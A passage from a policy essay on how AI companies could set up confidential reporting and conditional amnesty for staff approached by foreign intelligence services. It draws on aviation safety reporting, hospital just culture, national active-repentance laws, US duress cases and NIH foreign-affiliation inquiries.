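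A company needs to make both promises. The engineer in the earlier example has written two paid articles for a fake consultancy. If the company promises only not to use the report against the engineer, it can still dismiss them over emails that its monitoring software finds the following week. The engineer cannot know whether the software found the emails by chance or because the security team used the report to decide where to look. If the company promises only to waive the penalty for the articles, it can search the report for other offences, such as an undeclared trip or a careless remark about a colleague's project.

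It is hard to prove that evidence came from a source other than the employee's report, so the company should decide on the day of the report whether later evidence will count as independent. Whoever receives the report could check whether the employee is on a dated list of the security team's open inquiries. If not, the company would treat any later evidence about the same conduct as derived from the report. The recipient should collect the list on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has reported, so that asking for it doesn't expose the reporter.

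In its 1975 circular, the FAA also reserved the right to take "corrective or remedial action," which it said was not discipline. AI companies will want to copy this. A company could then say that cutting a researcher's access was not discipline, whether or not the researcher agreed.

### When the employer helps decide

The Aviation Safety Action Program involves the employer. An airline or repair company signs an agreement with the FAA and any union, and its staff then report to a company programme. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) explains that a committee with one member each from management, the employees and the FAA reviews the reports. The members decide by consensus, which means that each can accept the result even if they would have preferred another. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides.

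When the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The committee may require training or counselling, which should not appear in the employee's personnel file. If the employee doesn't complete the required training or counselling, the committee excludes the report. The company cannot use an accepted report to start or support discipline, but it can act on information it obtained independently.

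Several of the details would suit a company that expects foreign approaches. Since 2018 federal law has presumed that a voluntary report qualifies, so the committee needs a reason to reject it. The committee also disregards lateness when the report is the only source of information about the event, which avoids the harm of a hard deadline. When a report implicates a colleague who has not come forward, the committee can invite that colleague to report with the same protection. Without this rule, an engineer who reported a recruiter might expose a friend who had answered the same recruiter.

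The programme also limits what an employee loses by misjudging the rules. If the committee excludes a report because it involves crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence and the company can use it for discipline. For most other exclusions, the FAA learns only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and has to investigate for itself. An engineer who is unsure whether the company's promise covers a second paid article would have much less to fear under a similar rule.

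The committee rejects reports of intentional violations and of events outside the scope of employment. An AI company could not adopt these exclusions unchanged, because foreign recruiters work through gyms, dating apps and weekend consultancy, nearly all of it outside the scope of employment, and an engineer who hid a payment usually did so intentionally.

The committee would also need different members, because few AI engineers belong to a union and no regulator licenses them. Staff could elect one member, and the FAA's place could go to an outsider, such as a retired judge, whom neither management nor the security team can remove. Any party to the aviation agreement may withdraw at any time and for any reason, so a company that copies the model should state that withdrawal does not affect reports already made.

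### What hospitals learned about blame

The aviation rules depend on whether an act was inadvertent, reckless or intentional. Hospitals have developed similar distinctions into an approach called "just culture", which sorts conduct by what the person knew and chose and gives little weight to the resulting harm.

A nurse who picks up the wrong one of two similar vials has made an error, and the hospital should support the nurse and store the vials apart. If a nurse skips the barcode check because the scanner is slow and everyone on the ward skips it, that is risky behaviour, and the hospital should coach the nurse and fix the scanner. A nurse who knowingly takes a shortcut that could kill the patient is reckless and can expect discipline, even if the patient is unharmed.

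The same sorting works fairly well for foreign approaches. Answering a fake recruiter is an error. Accepting paid outside work without asking, because colleagues do it too, is risky behaviour. An engineer who has guessed who is paying and sends another article anyway is reckless. But the sorting is harder to apply in a company than in a hospital, which can usually assume a nurse acted in good faith. The company has to establish what the engineer knew and when, which is difficult because the foreign officer has tried to obscure it and a dishonest employee would lie about it.

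Hospitals also feared that patients' lawyers would obtain their internal reports. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its data and analysis of errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that often serves many hospitals and cannot be an insurer or a regulator. Material that the hospital prepares for this purpose and sends is privileged, so with limited exceptions nobody can obtain it by subpoena or pre-trial disclosure. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, which a lawyer can still use. Like the FAA's ban on use, the Act protects the report but still allows investigation of the event.

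The Act has worked only in part. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US health department, reports that more than half of acute-care hospitals used such an organisation by 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But some hospitals still doubt how far the legal protection extends and hesitate to share data for national use. Only 3 to 13 of the organisations contributed to the national database in any year between 2010 and 2022, while the government listed more than a hundred in 2023.

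The inspector general has also measured how much harm hospital reporting misses. Reviewers identified harm to a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then asked the hospitals for their incident reports. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that the reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events. According to hospital administrators, staff saw nothing reportable in 61% of all events, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time.

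Even if fear explained all of the 25%, a promise of no punishment that removed it would have raised the capture rate only to 39%. The true figure could be higher, because some staff may have called an event unreportable out of fear. But most of the shortfall seems to have come from people who didn't recognise what was happening, like Epshtein when a friendly stranger asked about his chairman.

A later study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals still missed about half of these events, often because they defined harm narrowly. It counted events captured by other surveillance systems as well as by incident reports, so the apparent improvement since 2012 may partly come from the wider count. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured.

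Fear of blame also persists. Nearly 20 years after the Act, a 2024 survey of 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals found that only 64% said their leaders treated people fairly after mistakes, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Some of the other 36% had no firm view, so not all of them feared punishment. Hospitals chose whether to take part, and AHRQ, the federal agency behind the survey, warns on its *SOPS Hospital Database* page that the results do not represent all US hospitals. The privilege keeps reports away from patients' lawyers, but it cannot stop a supervisor from thinking less of the nurse who wrote one.

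### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA's analysts can remove a pilot's identity from a report and still learn from it, because it doesn't matter which pilot reported a confusing clearance. But removing an employee's identity from a report of a foreign approach loses much of the information. The security team needs to know what systems the employee can reach, what the employee has already said and which colleagues the recruiter may try next. It may also have to protect the employee's parents.

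Removing names from reports would hide much less in an AI company than in aviation, where a pilot is one of thousands who report each month. If a company circulates an account of an approach to "a researcher with family in Tehran, at a conference in Singapore", everyone on the team will know who it was.

The timing differs as well. A pilot writes to NASA after the flight has landed, so taking five working days to first read the report does no harm. But a recruiter may expect the employee to answer the same night. The contact can also continue for months after the first report, so the receiver has to be able to go back to the employee, which NASA can't do once it has returned the identification strip.

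Aviation also has no adversary who studies the reports. NASA publishes a selection of them so that other crews can learn. A foreign service would learn just as readily from a bulletin that described how an engineer spotted a false consultancy. It might also use the reporting channel itself, for example by having a recruited employee file a false report to discredit a colleague or find out what the company knows.

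The exception for crimes is the hardest part of the aviation model to adapt. Very few pilots lose protection because of it, since drifting off an assigned altitude is not a crime, but an engineer who has sent controlled technical data to a foreign consultancy may have committed one. A company that copied the aviation exclusions word for word would deny protection to many of the employees who most need an amnesty.

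A company can still adopt much of the design. It can separate the people who receive reports from those who punish, promise both to waive penalties and not to use a report against the employee who made it, give that employee a dated receipt, and list in advance the few kinds of information the receiver must pass on.

### Anonymous or confidential?

An anonymous channel never reveals the reporter's identity to the receiver, while in a confidential channel the receiver knows it and agrees not to disclose it. NASA's system starts out confidential and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot.

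A company cannot base a no-fault rule on anonymous reports alone, because it cannot promise to keep someone in their job without knowing who they are. It also can't check an anonymous report against access logs, and a malicious colleague can file a false one without risking punishment.

Anonymity is most useful before an employee makes a report. An engineer who has had two odd lunches with an investor may only want to ask whether they count as an approach, and whether the promise of amnesty would cover accepting a plane ticket. A message system that identified the engineer by a code instead of a name would let an adviser reply and ask questions. The code could also serve as the receipt. If the engineer came forward a week later, the company would date the report from the first message, so time spent getting advice would not count against the deadline.

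Confidentiality depends on who needs which facts. The security team can warn staff about the recruiter's name, photograph and cover story without revealing who reported them. It needs the employee's identity to assess the damage, but the employee's manager and the personnel department often do not. The company should tell the employee at the start who will learn their name, because promising "strict confidence" and then telling nine people will do more harm than making a more modest promise and keeping it.

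### Choosing the receiver

Nobody appears to have tested which recipients work best for reports of foreign approaches, so the ratings below are judgements based on aviation, hospitals and how companies usually work.

| Receiver | Trust | Speed | Legal protection for what the employee says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Depends on the person, who also influences pay and promotion | Easy to reach, but has to pass the report on | None |
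| Security team | Good for clean cases, poor for anyone who fears an investigation | Fastest | Little, unless lawyers direct the inquiry |
| Ombudsperson | Good if independent of security and personnel | Hours to days | Weak, because US courts have rarely recognised a privilege |
| Outside lawyer | High if the lawyer acts for the employee | Days | Strongest, but it belongs to the lawyer's client |
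| Shared body | Potentially high, because the employer does not control it | Slowest | Contract only, unless legislators pass a law like the 2005 Act |

Managers are a poor choice to receive reports because they have no training in judging an approach and may feel obliged to tell their own superiors. The recruiter may also have approached the manager. But employees will often tell a manager first, so the company's promise should apply from that conversation. The manager's only task should be to put the employee in touch with the right person the same day.

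The security team is the natural choice for an employee who has nothing to hide, like the Google engineer at the gym. But for an engineer who has taken money, the security team is like the FAA in 1975, because it receives reports from the same people it monitors. It could assign monitoring and reports to separate groups, but employees outside the team couldn't see that separation.

An ombudsperson is a neutral official, outside the normal chain of command, who hears problems in confidence and explains the options. The company pays the ombudsperson's salary, but a receiver's powers and habits may matter more than who pays, since pilots use NASA's safety reporting system even though the FAA, their regulator, helps fund it. An ombudsperson who cannot discipline anyone, keeps few records and has protected confidences for years could earn similar trust. Ombudspersons often hold that telling them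 does not count as telling the company. An employee could therefore talk to one, believe the report was made and miss the deadline, so the company has to state that the conversation stops the deadline from running.

How a lawyer can use a report depends on whom the lawyer represents. A law firm that acts for the company owes its loyalty to the company, which can decide to give the employee's report to prosecutors. Employees who may have broken the law need their own lawyer, and the company can pay for one without making the choice for them. That lawyer can advise the employee before anyone else hears the report, but cannot warn colleagues or have an account shut down without the employee's consent.

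A body shared across companies could detect, for example, that the same "investor" has written to engineers at four of them, which no single employer could see from its own reports. It would also suit small companies that cannot afford specialists. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs the aviation action programme for 292 companies, which together produced 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). That averages fewer than four per company, too few to keep an expert at each one busy. The cost need not be an obstacle, since NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process its aviation reports.

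A shared body would have serious drawbacks. Hospitals hesitate to share data even with a federal statute to protect them, and AI companies would start with only contracts, which do not stop a subpoena. Rival employers who exchange information about named staff could also end up creating an informal blacklist. The body's files would list people at several leading laboratories whom foreign services had approached, along with what some of them were hiding, which would make the files an exceptionally attractive target for those services. A shared body should therefore hold details of recruiters and their methods and leave employees' names with their own companies. It would keep most of its value for spotting patterns, but a frightened engineer could not go to it for help.

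An engineer who ignored a strange message and one who has been paid twice are best served by different receivers. A company can let employees report to the security team or, if they are unwilling to do that, to an ombudsperson, with an independent lawyer available on request. The ombudsperson would pass on the recruiter's details immediately if this does not identify the employee, but would withhold information about the employee's own conduct for a fixed period, perhaps two days, while the employee takes advice. A committee like the one in aviation would then decide whether the promise covers the case.

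Some employees who would have gone straight to security will use the slower second route, which gives the foreign officer two extra days. But when an engineer would otherwise have said nothing, the company loses two days instead of several months. The better the security team's reputation, the fewer employees will need the second route.

The ombudsperson also needs exceptions to confidentiality, and employees have to know them before they speak. These include danger to someone's life and a theft still in progress, such as a copy of model weights leaving the company that night. The company may also have legal duties to notify the government, which no internal promise can remove. NASA's system shows that people will accept exceptions if they are few and fixed. Connell told AOPA that it helped that the legislation named NASA rather than just "some third party". Employees would have similar reason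 to prefer a promise that names the office, the person who runs it and everyone that person may tell.

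## Who qualifies after giving a foreign state something

A committee deciding whether the company's promise covers a case needs a rule for employees who have already handed something over. Several countries have such a rule in their criminal law. Lawyers call it active repentance, and it gives a lighter punishment or none to an offender who stops and discloses voluntarily. Legislators had to decide how much a person can give away and still be forgiven, and the committee faces the same question. The laws deal with spies and state secrets, however, while a company can do little worse to an employee than dismiss and sue them.

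### Laws that forgive recruited agents

In Germany, anyone who works for a foreign power to obtain or pass on state secrets, or tells that power they are willing to, faces up to five years in prison or a fine. Under section 98(2) of the Criminal Code, in the English translation published by juris, a court may reduce the penalty or impose none if the offender voluntarily stops and tells an authority what they know. But offenders whom the foreign power forced into the work incur no penalty under the section if they voluntarily stop and immediately disclose what they know.

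Section 99(3) applies the same rules to people who work for a foreign intelligence service against Germany, even if the information they supply is not secret. "Forced" may be too strong a translation, because the German text, in a 1972 printing reproduced by GVOON, uses *gedrängt*, which is closer to "pressed". The guarantee may well cover pressure that falls short of violence.

The guarantee does not cover especially serious cases, such as when an official abuses a position of trust. Section 98(2) also does not protect anyone who has committed treason, which means giving a foreign power a state secret and so risking serious harm to Germany's external security. Treason carries a minimum sentence of one year in prison.

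Ukraine cuts off eligibility much earlier. Article 111 of its criminal code frees a citizen from liability for treason only if they have done nothing the foreign state asked for and have voluntarily reported both the relationship and the task. *The practice of application of Article 111 of the Criminal Code*, by the Kharkiv human rights group KHPG, gives the wording.

One man qualified even though he had signed papers for the KGB, the Belarusian security service. He had lived in Belarus with his wife for 11 years when the authorities withdrew his residence permit in June 2017. On a visit the next month, a KGB officer threatened to deport him and ban him from the country. He signed, and the officer asked for information about border guards, police and local people who had fought in eastern Ukraine. After returning home, he told the Ukrainian security service everything. According to Belsat,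 investigators still opened a treason case against him in October, with a possible sentence of 12 to 15 years. A court released him in January 2018 because he had come forward and investigators had found no damage to the state.

The exemption worked, but only after the person had been the subject of a treason case for about three months. Nobody knows how often it works. KHPG counted 382 treason proceedings opened between 2014 and 2019 and 29 closed, but did not separate cases closed because people reported themselves from cases that prosecutors dropped for other reasons.

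Chinese law is more forgiving of what a person has already done. Anyone who has spied and then surrenders may receive a lighter punishment or none. Under Article 55 in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), people whom a hostile organisation coerced or induced into joining it abroad may escape liability if they confess in good time and show repentance. They can confess at an embassy, to the state security authorities or through their employer. The German, Ukrainian and Lithuanian provisions do not mention employers.

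The Ministry of State Security has published a case in which it applied the rule, reported in Global Times' *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage* (2024). By the ministry's account, foreign agents detained a Chinese scholar named Li on a research trip and threatened him with life imprisonment. He signed a cooperation agreement and gave them internal research information. They told him to keep reporting from China or they would expose him. Li went to the authorities when he got home, and they cleared him of liability and protected him in his later work. The ministry tells such stories to encourage confessions, and outsiders cannot check this one. If the account is accurate, Li received a full exemption even though he had handed over information. Article 111 would have denied him that exemption in Ukraine.

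Lithuania has gone furthest towards a firm guarantee. Under the *Lietuvos Respublikos baudžiamojo kodekso 91, 118 ir 119 straipsnių pakeitimo įstatymas* (2022), an amendment passed by the Seimas, Lithuania's parliament, a spy goes free if they confess before becoming a formal suspect and actively help to identify the foreign state's representatives, even if they have already passed on state secrets. A person can use the exemption only once, and not at all if someone died or the spying had other grave consequences. What appears to be an earlier draft from the Lithuanian Government made release optional, but parliament made it mandatory.

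The same amendment that made confession safer also raised the minimum sentence for spying from two years to four and, for the more serious form, from three to six. The Baltic Times' *Ministry proposes tougher punishments for spies in Lithuania* (2021) described the two changes as a package when the defence ministry proposed them.

Seimas' *Baudžiamojo kodekso 114, 118, 119, 120 ir 121 straipsnių pakeitimo įstatymas* (2024) later extended the spying offence from state secrets to official secrets, a lower category, but left the exemption unchanged. For the less serious form of spying, the exemption still refers only to state secrets. A sensible court would probably read it generously, but someone deciding whether to confess might not want to rely on that. A company that adds a new rule for staff should therefore check that its amnesty covers breaches of it.

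### Have people used these offers?

In *How to recognise whether hostile states intelligence services target Lithuania or not*, Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) invites people already involved with Russian or Belarusian services to take advantage of the amnesty. VSD gives no figure there for how many have done so.

Under an older Lithuanian scheme, people who had worked secretly for the Soviet KGB could confess from February 2000 to a special commission, which guaranteed them 15 years of confidentiality, according to the public broadcaster LRT (2025). The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuanian parliament classifies data on ex-KGB collaborators for 75 years* reports that some 1,589 people came forward. That is a large number for a small country, but they were confessing to work for a state that no longer existed, and most of them probably feared exposure rather than prison. An active agent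 would therefore find it harder to confess.

Estonia's Internal Security Service (KAPO) wrote in its review of 2018 that many people had come to talk about their contacts with Russian services, while others had failed to do so and "faced much more severe consequences". It also counted 18 people convicted since 2008 of treason or other crimes committed with Russian services. The service gave no figure for how many people came forward, and it wants more to do so.

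There is evidence that members of Taiwan's armed forces make reports, but not that those who do are forgiven. A defence ministry spokesperson told reporters that officers themselves had reported most of the recently uncovered cases, according to the Taipei Times (2023). *MND News Report* (2024), from Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, credits the security agencies and reports from military personnel with exposing a woman surnamed Lee, who offered loans to serving and former soldiers to recruit them. It is unclear from either statement whether any of those who reported had already taken money or given something in return.

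### Five tests

The four laws can be compared by what they require of the person who confesses.

| | Germany | Ukraine | Lithuania | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Must stop and disclose voluntarily | Must report voluntarily | Must confess before becoming a suspect | Must surrender or confess |
| Promptness | "Immediately", for the guarantee only | Before carrying out any request | No separate deadline | "In a timely manner", for those recruited abroad |
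| Harm already done | Treason excluded | Any requested act excluded | Death or other grave consequences excluded | No fixed limit |
| Completeness | What the person knows | The relationship and the task | Active help in identifying the handlers | A confession, with repentance if recruited abroad |
| Coercion | Needed for the guarantee only | Not needed | Not needed | Coercion or inducement, for those recruited abroad |

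The exemptions differ most in how they treat harm. On a literal reading, the Ukrainian exemption would not cover an engineer who had written one article from public sources at a foreign officer's request. In Lithuania, someone who had passed on actual secrets could still be exempt.

An advantage of Lithuania's test of voluntariness is that the date someone becomes a suspect is recorded. Companies have no formal suspect status, but the dated list of open inquiries that the security team gives to the receiver would also provide a recorded date.

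The German wording on how complete a disclosure must be is the safest to copy. An employee who knows a handler only as "William" on an encrypted app can tell the company everything they know and still not help it identify anyone. If protection depended on results, whether an employee qualified would depend partly on how careless the handler had been.

Lithuania's limit of one exemption per person is a reasonable answer to the worry that people will come to rely on forgiveness. A company that adopts it should count only breaches toward the limit, because a foreign service that has found a weak point in an engineer's life may well try again. The engineer should be able to report each new approach as safely as the first.

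Each of the four laws allows some leniency for people who were not coerced, and a company should too. If only threatened employees qualified, an employee who had taken money out of vanity or greed would have a strong reason to invent a threat.

### Why duress seldom helps in the United States

American espionage and trade-secret statutes contain no comparable promise to people who come forward. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges and judges can give a lighter sentence, but an engineer who acted under threat would have to argue duress to win an acquittal.

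Courts word the duress defence differently, but the defendant usually has to show an immediate threat of death or serious injury, a well-founded fear that it would be carried out, and no reasonable way to escape it without breaking the law. A threat to a close relative can count. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), a woman who had lied to buy guns testified that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she refused. The Supreme Court upheld her conviction and ruled that she had to prove she had more likely than not acted under duress.

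Suppose that security officers visit the parents of an engineer in San Francisco and suggest that the father could lose his pension, or go to prison, unless the engineer sends a document by the end of the month. Neither outcome is, on its face, death or serious injury. A month is also long enough to call the FBI, so prosecutors would argue that the engineer had a lawful alternative. The engineer could truthfully reply that the FBI cannot protect a pensioner in another country, but that may not be enough if the danger to the father was not immediate.

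A threat against a defendant's family has sometimes been enough to get a duress defense to a jury. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), traffickers had threatened the wife and child of a Colombian taxi driver to make him carry cocaine to the United States. The trial judge refused to let him argue duress, but an appeals court reversed. The traffickers were watching him, and he believed that the local police were corrupt. An engineer could make much the same argument if the police themselves were watching the engineer's family.

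But the taxi driver made only one trip. A foreign service that threatens a family usually wants a relationship that lasts years, and the engineer can seek help in any quiet week. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the Supreme Court took a similar view of prisoners who said they had escaped from a Washington jail because of threats and violence there. It held that they needed evidence of a genuine effort to return to custody once the pressure had eased.

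The man recruited by the Belarusian KGB would almost certainly have failed the American test, since the officer threatened only to deport him and bar him from returning. A company can use a test closer to the German idea of a person who was pressed, because it is not deciding whether to excuse a crime. It should be more lenient about what a coerced employee did and how long they took to report it. Whether the employee can keep their access is a separate question.

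### Reports that came late or left things out

In June 2023 a Chinese university student surnamed He rang the state security hotline and gave a false account of his dealings with a foreign spy agency. He said that it had asked him for official documents and he had refused, and that he had later contacted it again and tricked it out of tens of thousands of yuan to help the authorities catch the spies. He was in debt and had approached the agency himself. *Debt-laden student worked with spies* (Yang, 2024) reports that he had taken photographs in restricted military zones and collected classified information for money. During the interview he tried to find out what else the officers knew, according to *China's state security authority unveils details of college student* (Global Times, 2024).

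According to the ministry, he told the truth only after the officers caught him lying and confronted him. His full confession led them to what the ministry called a major espionage case, and he received a lenient punishment but not an exemption. The ministry described the confession as voluntary, but the order of events matters more than that description.

A company's interviewer should therefore let the employee finish before revealing anything the security team has found. Otherwise a dishonest employee can admit only what the evidence shows, and employees who would have disclosed everything unprompted cannot prove it.

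Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, brought investigators much of the evidence against him. A supposed recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn in February 2017, and he travelled to Shanghai twice that spring to meet men who worked for Chinese intelligence. On his way home in April, customs officers in Chicago found $16,500 in undeclared cash. In May he told the CIA and then the FBI about the meetings and showed agents a phone his contacts had given him for secret messages. He said he had given them only unclassified papers. But the phone still displayed messages he seems to have expected it to hide, showing that he had offered and sent more than he admitted. His lawyers argued that he had been trying to expose the Chinese officers. A jury convicted him in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

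He reported within about three months, sooner than many recruits would. But he did so after the customs search, so it is doubtful how voluntary the report was. His account was also plainly incomplete, and a company could fairly refuse him protection for that alone.

Most people who leave something out will be less calculating than Mallory. A frightened employee may omit an affair or a colleague's name in the first interview. If any omission cancels the whole amnesty, that employee has no reason to correct it later. A better term would let the employee add to the account for, say, two weeks after the interview, with a lawyer's help and before the company discloses what it knows. Someone who is still hiding a transfer at the end of that period is doing so deliberately.

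The GE Aviation engineer whom Xu Yanjun tried to recruit did not report himself. He accepted an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing, went there in June 2017 without telling GE about the talk, and met Xu, who was using a false name. The FBI found the engineer and questioned him that November. He agreed to help, and prosecutors did not charge him. The correspondence with Xu continued under the bureau's direction until Xu travelled to Belgium to meet him, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence.

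He would not have qualified for amnesty under any rule that requires an employee to come forward first. Yet he made it possible for the United States to put a Chinese intelligence officer on trial. A company could make a smaller offer to people in his position, counting full cooperation after discovery in their favour but guaranteeing nothing. If this offer were as generous as the one for self-reporting, employees would have no need to report before the FBI contacted them.

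The Justice Department praised GE's cooperation and internal controls but did not mention in its announcements whether the engineer kept his job. The case shows that cooperation can spare someone prosecution, but it gives other engineers no assurance about their careers.

### From an unanswered message to model weights

An engineer is offered $500 on LinkedIn for an article, deletes the message without replying, and mentions it three months later. This calls for no-fault treatment because the engineer did nothing that needs forgiving. The delay should not count against them.

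Conditional amnesty is easy to defend for an engineer who writes two articles from public sources for a consultancy, takes $600, works out that a foreign state is paying and reports it within a week. The articles do little harm, but writing them breaks the company's rule on outside work. The company can promise in advance that an engineer in this position will keep the job in return for giving up the money, handing over the messages and telling the whole story.

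After visiting her parents, an engineer is threatened into sending a foreign officer the names of six colleagues and what they work on. She reports it two weeks later. Conditional amnesty is still defensible, and she should face no discipline. The disclosure does real harm, though, because the officer now has six more people to approach, and the company has to warn them without revealing how it knows. A German court might decide that a report made after two weeks was not made "immediately", but a company can allow for the time it took her to find out whether her parents were safe.

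In one hypothetical case, an engineer accepts $20,000 for internal notes on how the company trains its models, knowing that the buyer works for a foreign state, and comes forward six months later. No one was investigating, and the engineer's account is complete. But the engineer acted for money and delayed reporting the sale, and the foreign state still has the method. A promise to keep the engineer employed would be hard to explain to anyone who had refused the same offer.

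A narrower conditional amnesty can still be justified, because without one the employee would probably sell again. The company could promise to pay for an independent lawyer and not to sue for more than the $20,000, and let the committee decide whether the employee keeps the job. Under the Lithuanian law, the same conduct with state secrets could earn a complete exemption unless it had grave consequences. Most employers wouldn't accept that much, but a state can free a spy without having to keep employing them.

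A company cannot defend giving no-fault treatment or amnesty once a foreign state has a copy of an advanced model's weights. The company cannot get them back, and whoever holds them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. Lithuania likewise excludes cases with grave consequences, and section 98(2) does not cover treason. The company cannot promise leniency in advance, even to an engineer who acted under a terrible threat, though it may decide to show some afterwards.

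If an engineer has copied the weights to a drive but not yet handed it over, the company can still prevent the loss entirely, and recovering the drive would be well worth granting the limited amnesty for the sold training method. Lithuanian law likewise covers a spy who has collected secrets but not delivered them. Eligibility should depend on whether the material has left the company's reach, since a rule based on which file was copied would give the engineer no reason to stop at the last moment.

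### A sharp line or a way back

Some security teams would prefer to end eligibility at the first thing an employee does for a foreign state, as Ukraine does. This rule is easy to remember and avoids arguments about how much a document was worth. It also prevents a foreign officer from reassuring a recruit that the amnesty still covers the next favour. In one sense, it is fairer to a colleague who also needed money but refused the offer.

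The Lithuanian defence ministry argued for its proposed exemption on the grounds that recruitment is a gradual process rather than a single clear choice. According to Kaunieciams.lt, the ministry wrote in its explanatory note that hostile services may spend several years on one person. They move from trivial errands to secrets so gradually that the person hardly notices, and they deliberately make it difficult to refuse. The ministry concluded that what a recruit could tell the authorities would do more for national security than punishing the recruit.

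Arnold Sinisalu, then head of Estonia's Internal Security Service, said that Deniss Metsavas, an army officer who spied for Russian military intelligence, "got entangled" and "cut off his escape route", according to Eesti.ca. Re:Baltica's *The Hunter Becomes the Prey* describes how Sergejus Pusinas, a Lithuanian air force captain, went from a winter hunt in 2012 to a conviction for spying five years later. In Taiwan, Chinese agents often lend soldiers money and later offer to cancel the debt or the interest in exchange for information, according to FTV News' *CCP's infiltration of Taiwan's military broadens to include rank-and-file soldiers* (2026).

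A foreign state can exploit a secret for decades. Russian intelligence has sought out former KGB collaborators who never declared their past and now hold public office in Lithuania, according to an intelligence report quoted in The Lithuania Tribune's *Law on KGB agents would seriously harm Lithuanian security*. Those who confessed were taught how to protect themselves from such pressure.

This evidence is biased, because security services want people to come forward and a convicted spy would rather seem to have been trapped than to have spied for money. No one can know whether Metsavas would have reported himself if the terms had been better. But the Five Eyes bulletin also describes the gradual method that the Baltic services describe.

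Few people recognise the first favour for what it is, so a strict rule at that point would mostly give them a reason to hide it. The strict rule should apply later, when an employee transfers something the company cannot recover, such as a model's weights. Someone who smuggles out weights does so knowingly, whereas an engineer may write an article for a foreign intelligence service without realising who it is for.

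## How to treat undisclosed past affiliations

An employee who has done nothing for a foreign state since joining a company may still have past foreign ties that the company doesn't know about, such as an advisory post in Shanghai or a grant from a foreign ministry. A company that starts asking about such ties has to decide how to treat honest answers that come years late. American universities and research funders have faced this problem since 2018, mostly over links with China.

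### What the investigators looked for

Scientists who apply for US federal grants have to list their other posts and research funding, so that the agency can judge whether they have time for the project and whether someone else is already paying for it. Investigators looked for foreign posts and funding missing from those lists, especially second posts at Chinese universities, Chinese research grants and participation in talent programmes. Talent programmes are state schemes that recruit researchers abroad with money, laboratories or titles. China's Thousand Talents Plan was the best known.

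Joining such a programme was generally legal. The White House's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022) describes many of these programmes as legitimate but warns that some "encourage or direct unethical and even criminal behaviors".

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, found about half of its cases by comparing grant paperwork with published papers, in which authors name their employers and funders. It then emailed each scientist's university to ask for an investigation. The emails began in late 2018 and went to about 100 institutions, according to Science's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023). NIH cannot dismiss a professor, but universities depend on its grants, so they had a strong reason to act.

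By 12 June 2026, NIH had raised 273 cases with employers. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them involved an undisclosed affiliation, 72% undisclosed grant support and 51% an undisclosed talent award. NIH found no violation in fewer than 4% of the cases.

### Many dismissals, few convictions

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was separate from the NIH inquiries and better known. It covered hacking, espionage and trade secret theft, and it also prosecuted academics, mostly for grant fraud, false statements or tax offences. The department never defined a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to make their own counts. The NIH inquiries were mostly administrative, and some are still open.

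| Who the count covers | Number | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists named in allegations to NIH since 2017 | 721 | June 2026 |
| Cases NIH took up with the employer | 273 | June 2026 |
| Of these, scientists who resigned or lost their jobs | 122 | June 2026 |
| Of these, scientists who stayed but whose employer took them off NIH grants | 57 | June 2026 |
| Of these, scientists convicted of a crime | 3 | June 2026 |
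| China Initiative defendants of every kind, in 77 cases | 150 | Late 2021 |
| US-based academics indicted under the initiative | About 20 | About three years in |
| Of these, academics who pleaded guilty or whom a court convicted | 4 | About three years in |
| Researchers suspended from all federal funding after inquiries by the National Science Foundation (NSF) | 9 | 2021 |
| Researchers debarred after NSF inquiries | 4 | 2021 |

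Some people appear in more than one row. The figure for all defendants comes from AAJA Voices' *It Won't Take Long Until It's My Turn*. The count of academics comes from an MIT Technology Review investigation cited by The Wire China, which notes that prosecutors formally accused only one of the 20 of stealing secrets. The NSF sanctions data come from Thomas (2022), *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter*.

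For every scientist convicted in an NIH case, about 40 left their jobs. NIH had counted 54 job losses by June 2020, according to *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* in Science. The count was nearly 100 by the end of 2021. A scientist deciding whether to correct an old form therefore had much more reason to fear losing their job than being convicted.

### What disclosure bought

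In the 85 cases that NIH labels "self-disclosure", 46 scientists (54%) resigned or lost their jobs, compared with 47 (35%) in the 135 cases that NIH staff discovered. On these figures, scientists appear to fare worse if they come forward than if they wait for NIH to notice.

That reading is probably wrong. Valdez and colleagues do not define self-disclosure, and the term may mean that a university reported one of its staff. The Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida accounted for a sizeable share of these cases. A university that has investigated a professor may well dismiss them and tell NIH at about the same time. The self-disclosed cases were also somewhat more serious, since 48% involved an undisclosed talent award, compared with 37% of those NIH staff found. The figures can't show what happened to scientists who corrected their own records, but NIH's published results would not have reassured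 a frightened scientist.

The individual cases show more clearly what disclosure did and did not achieve.

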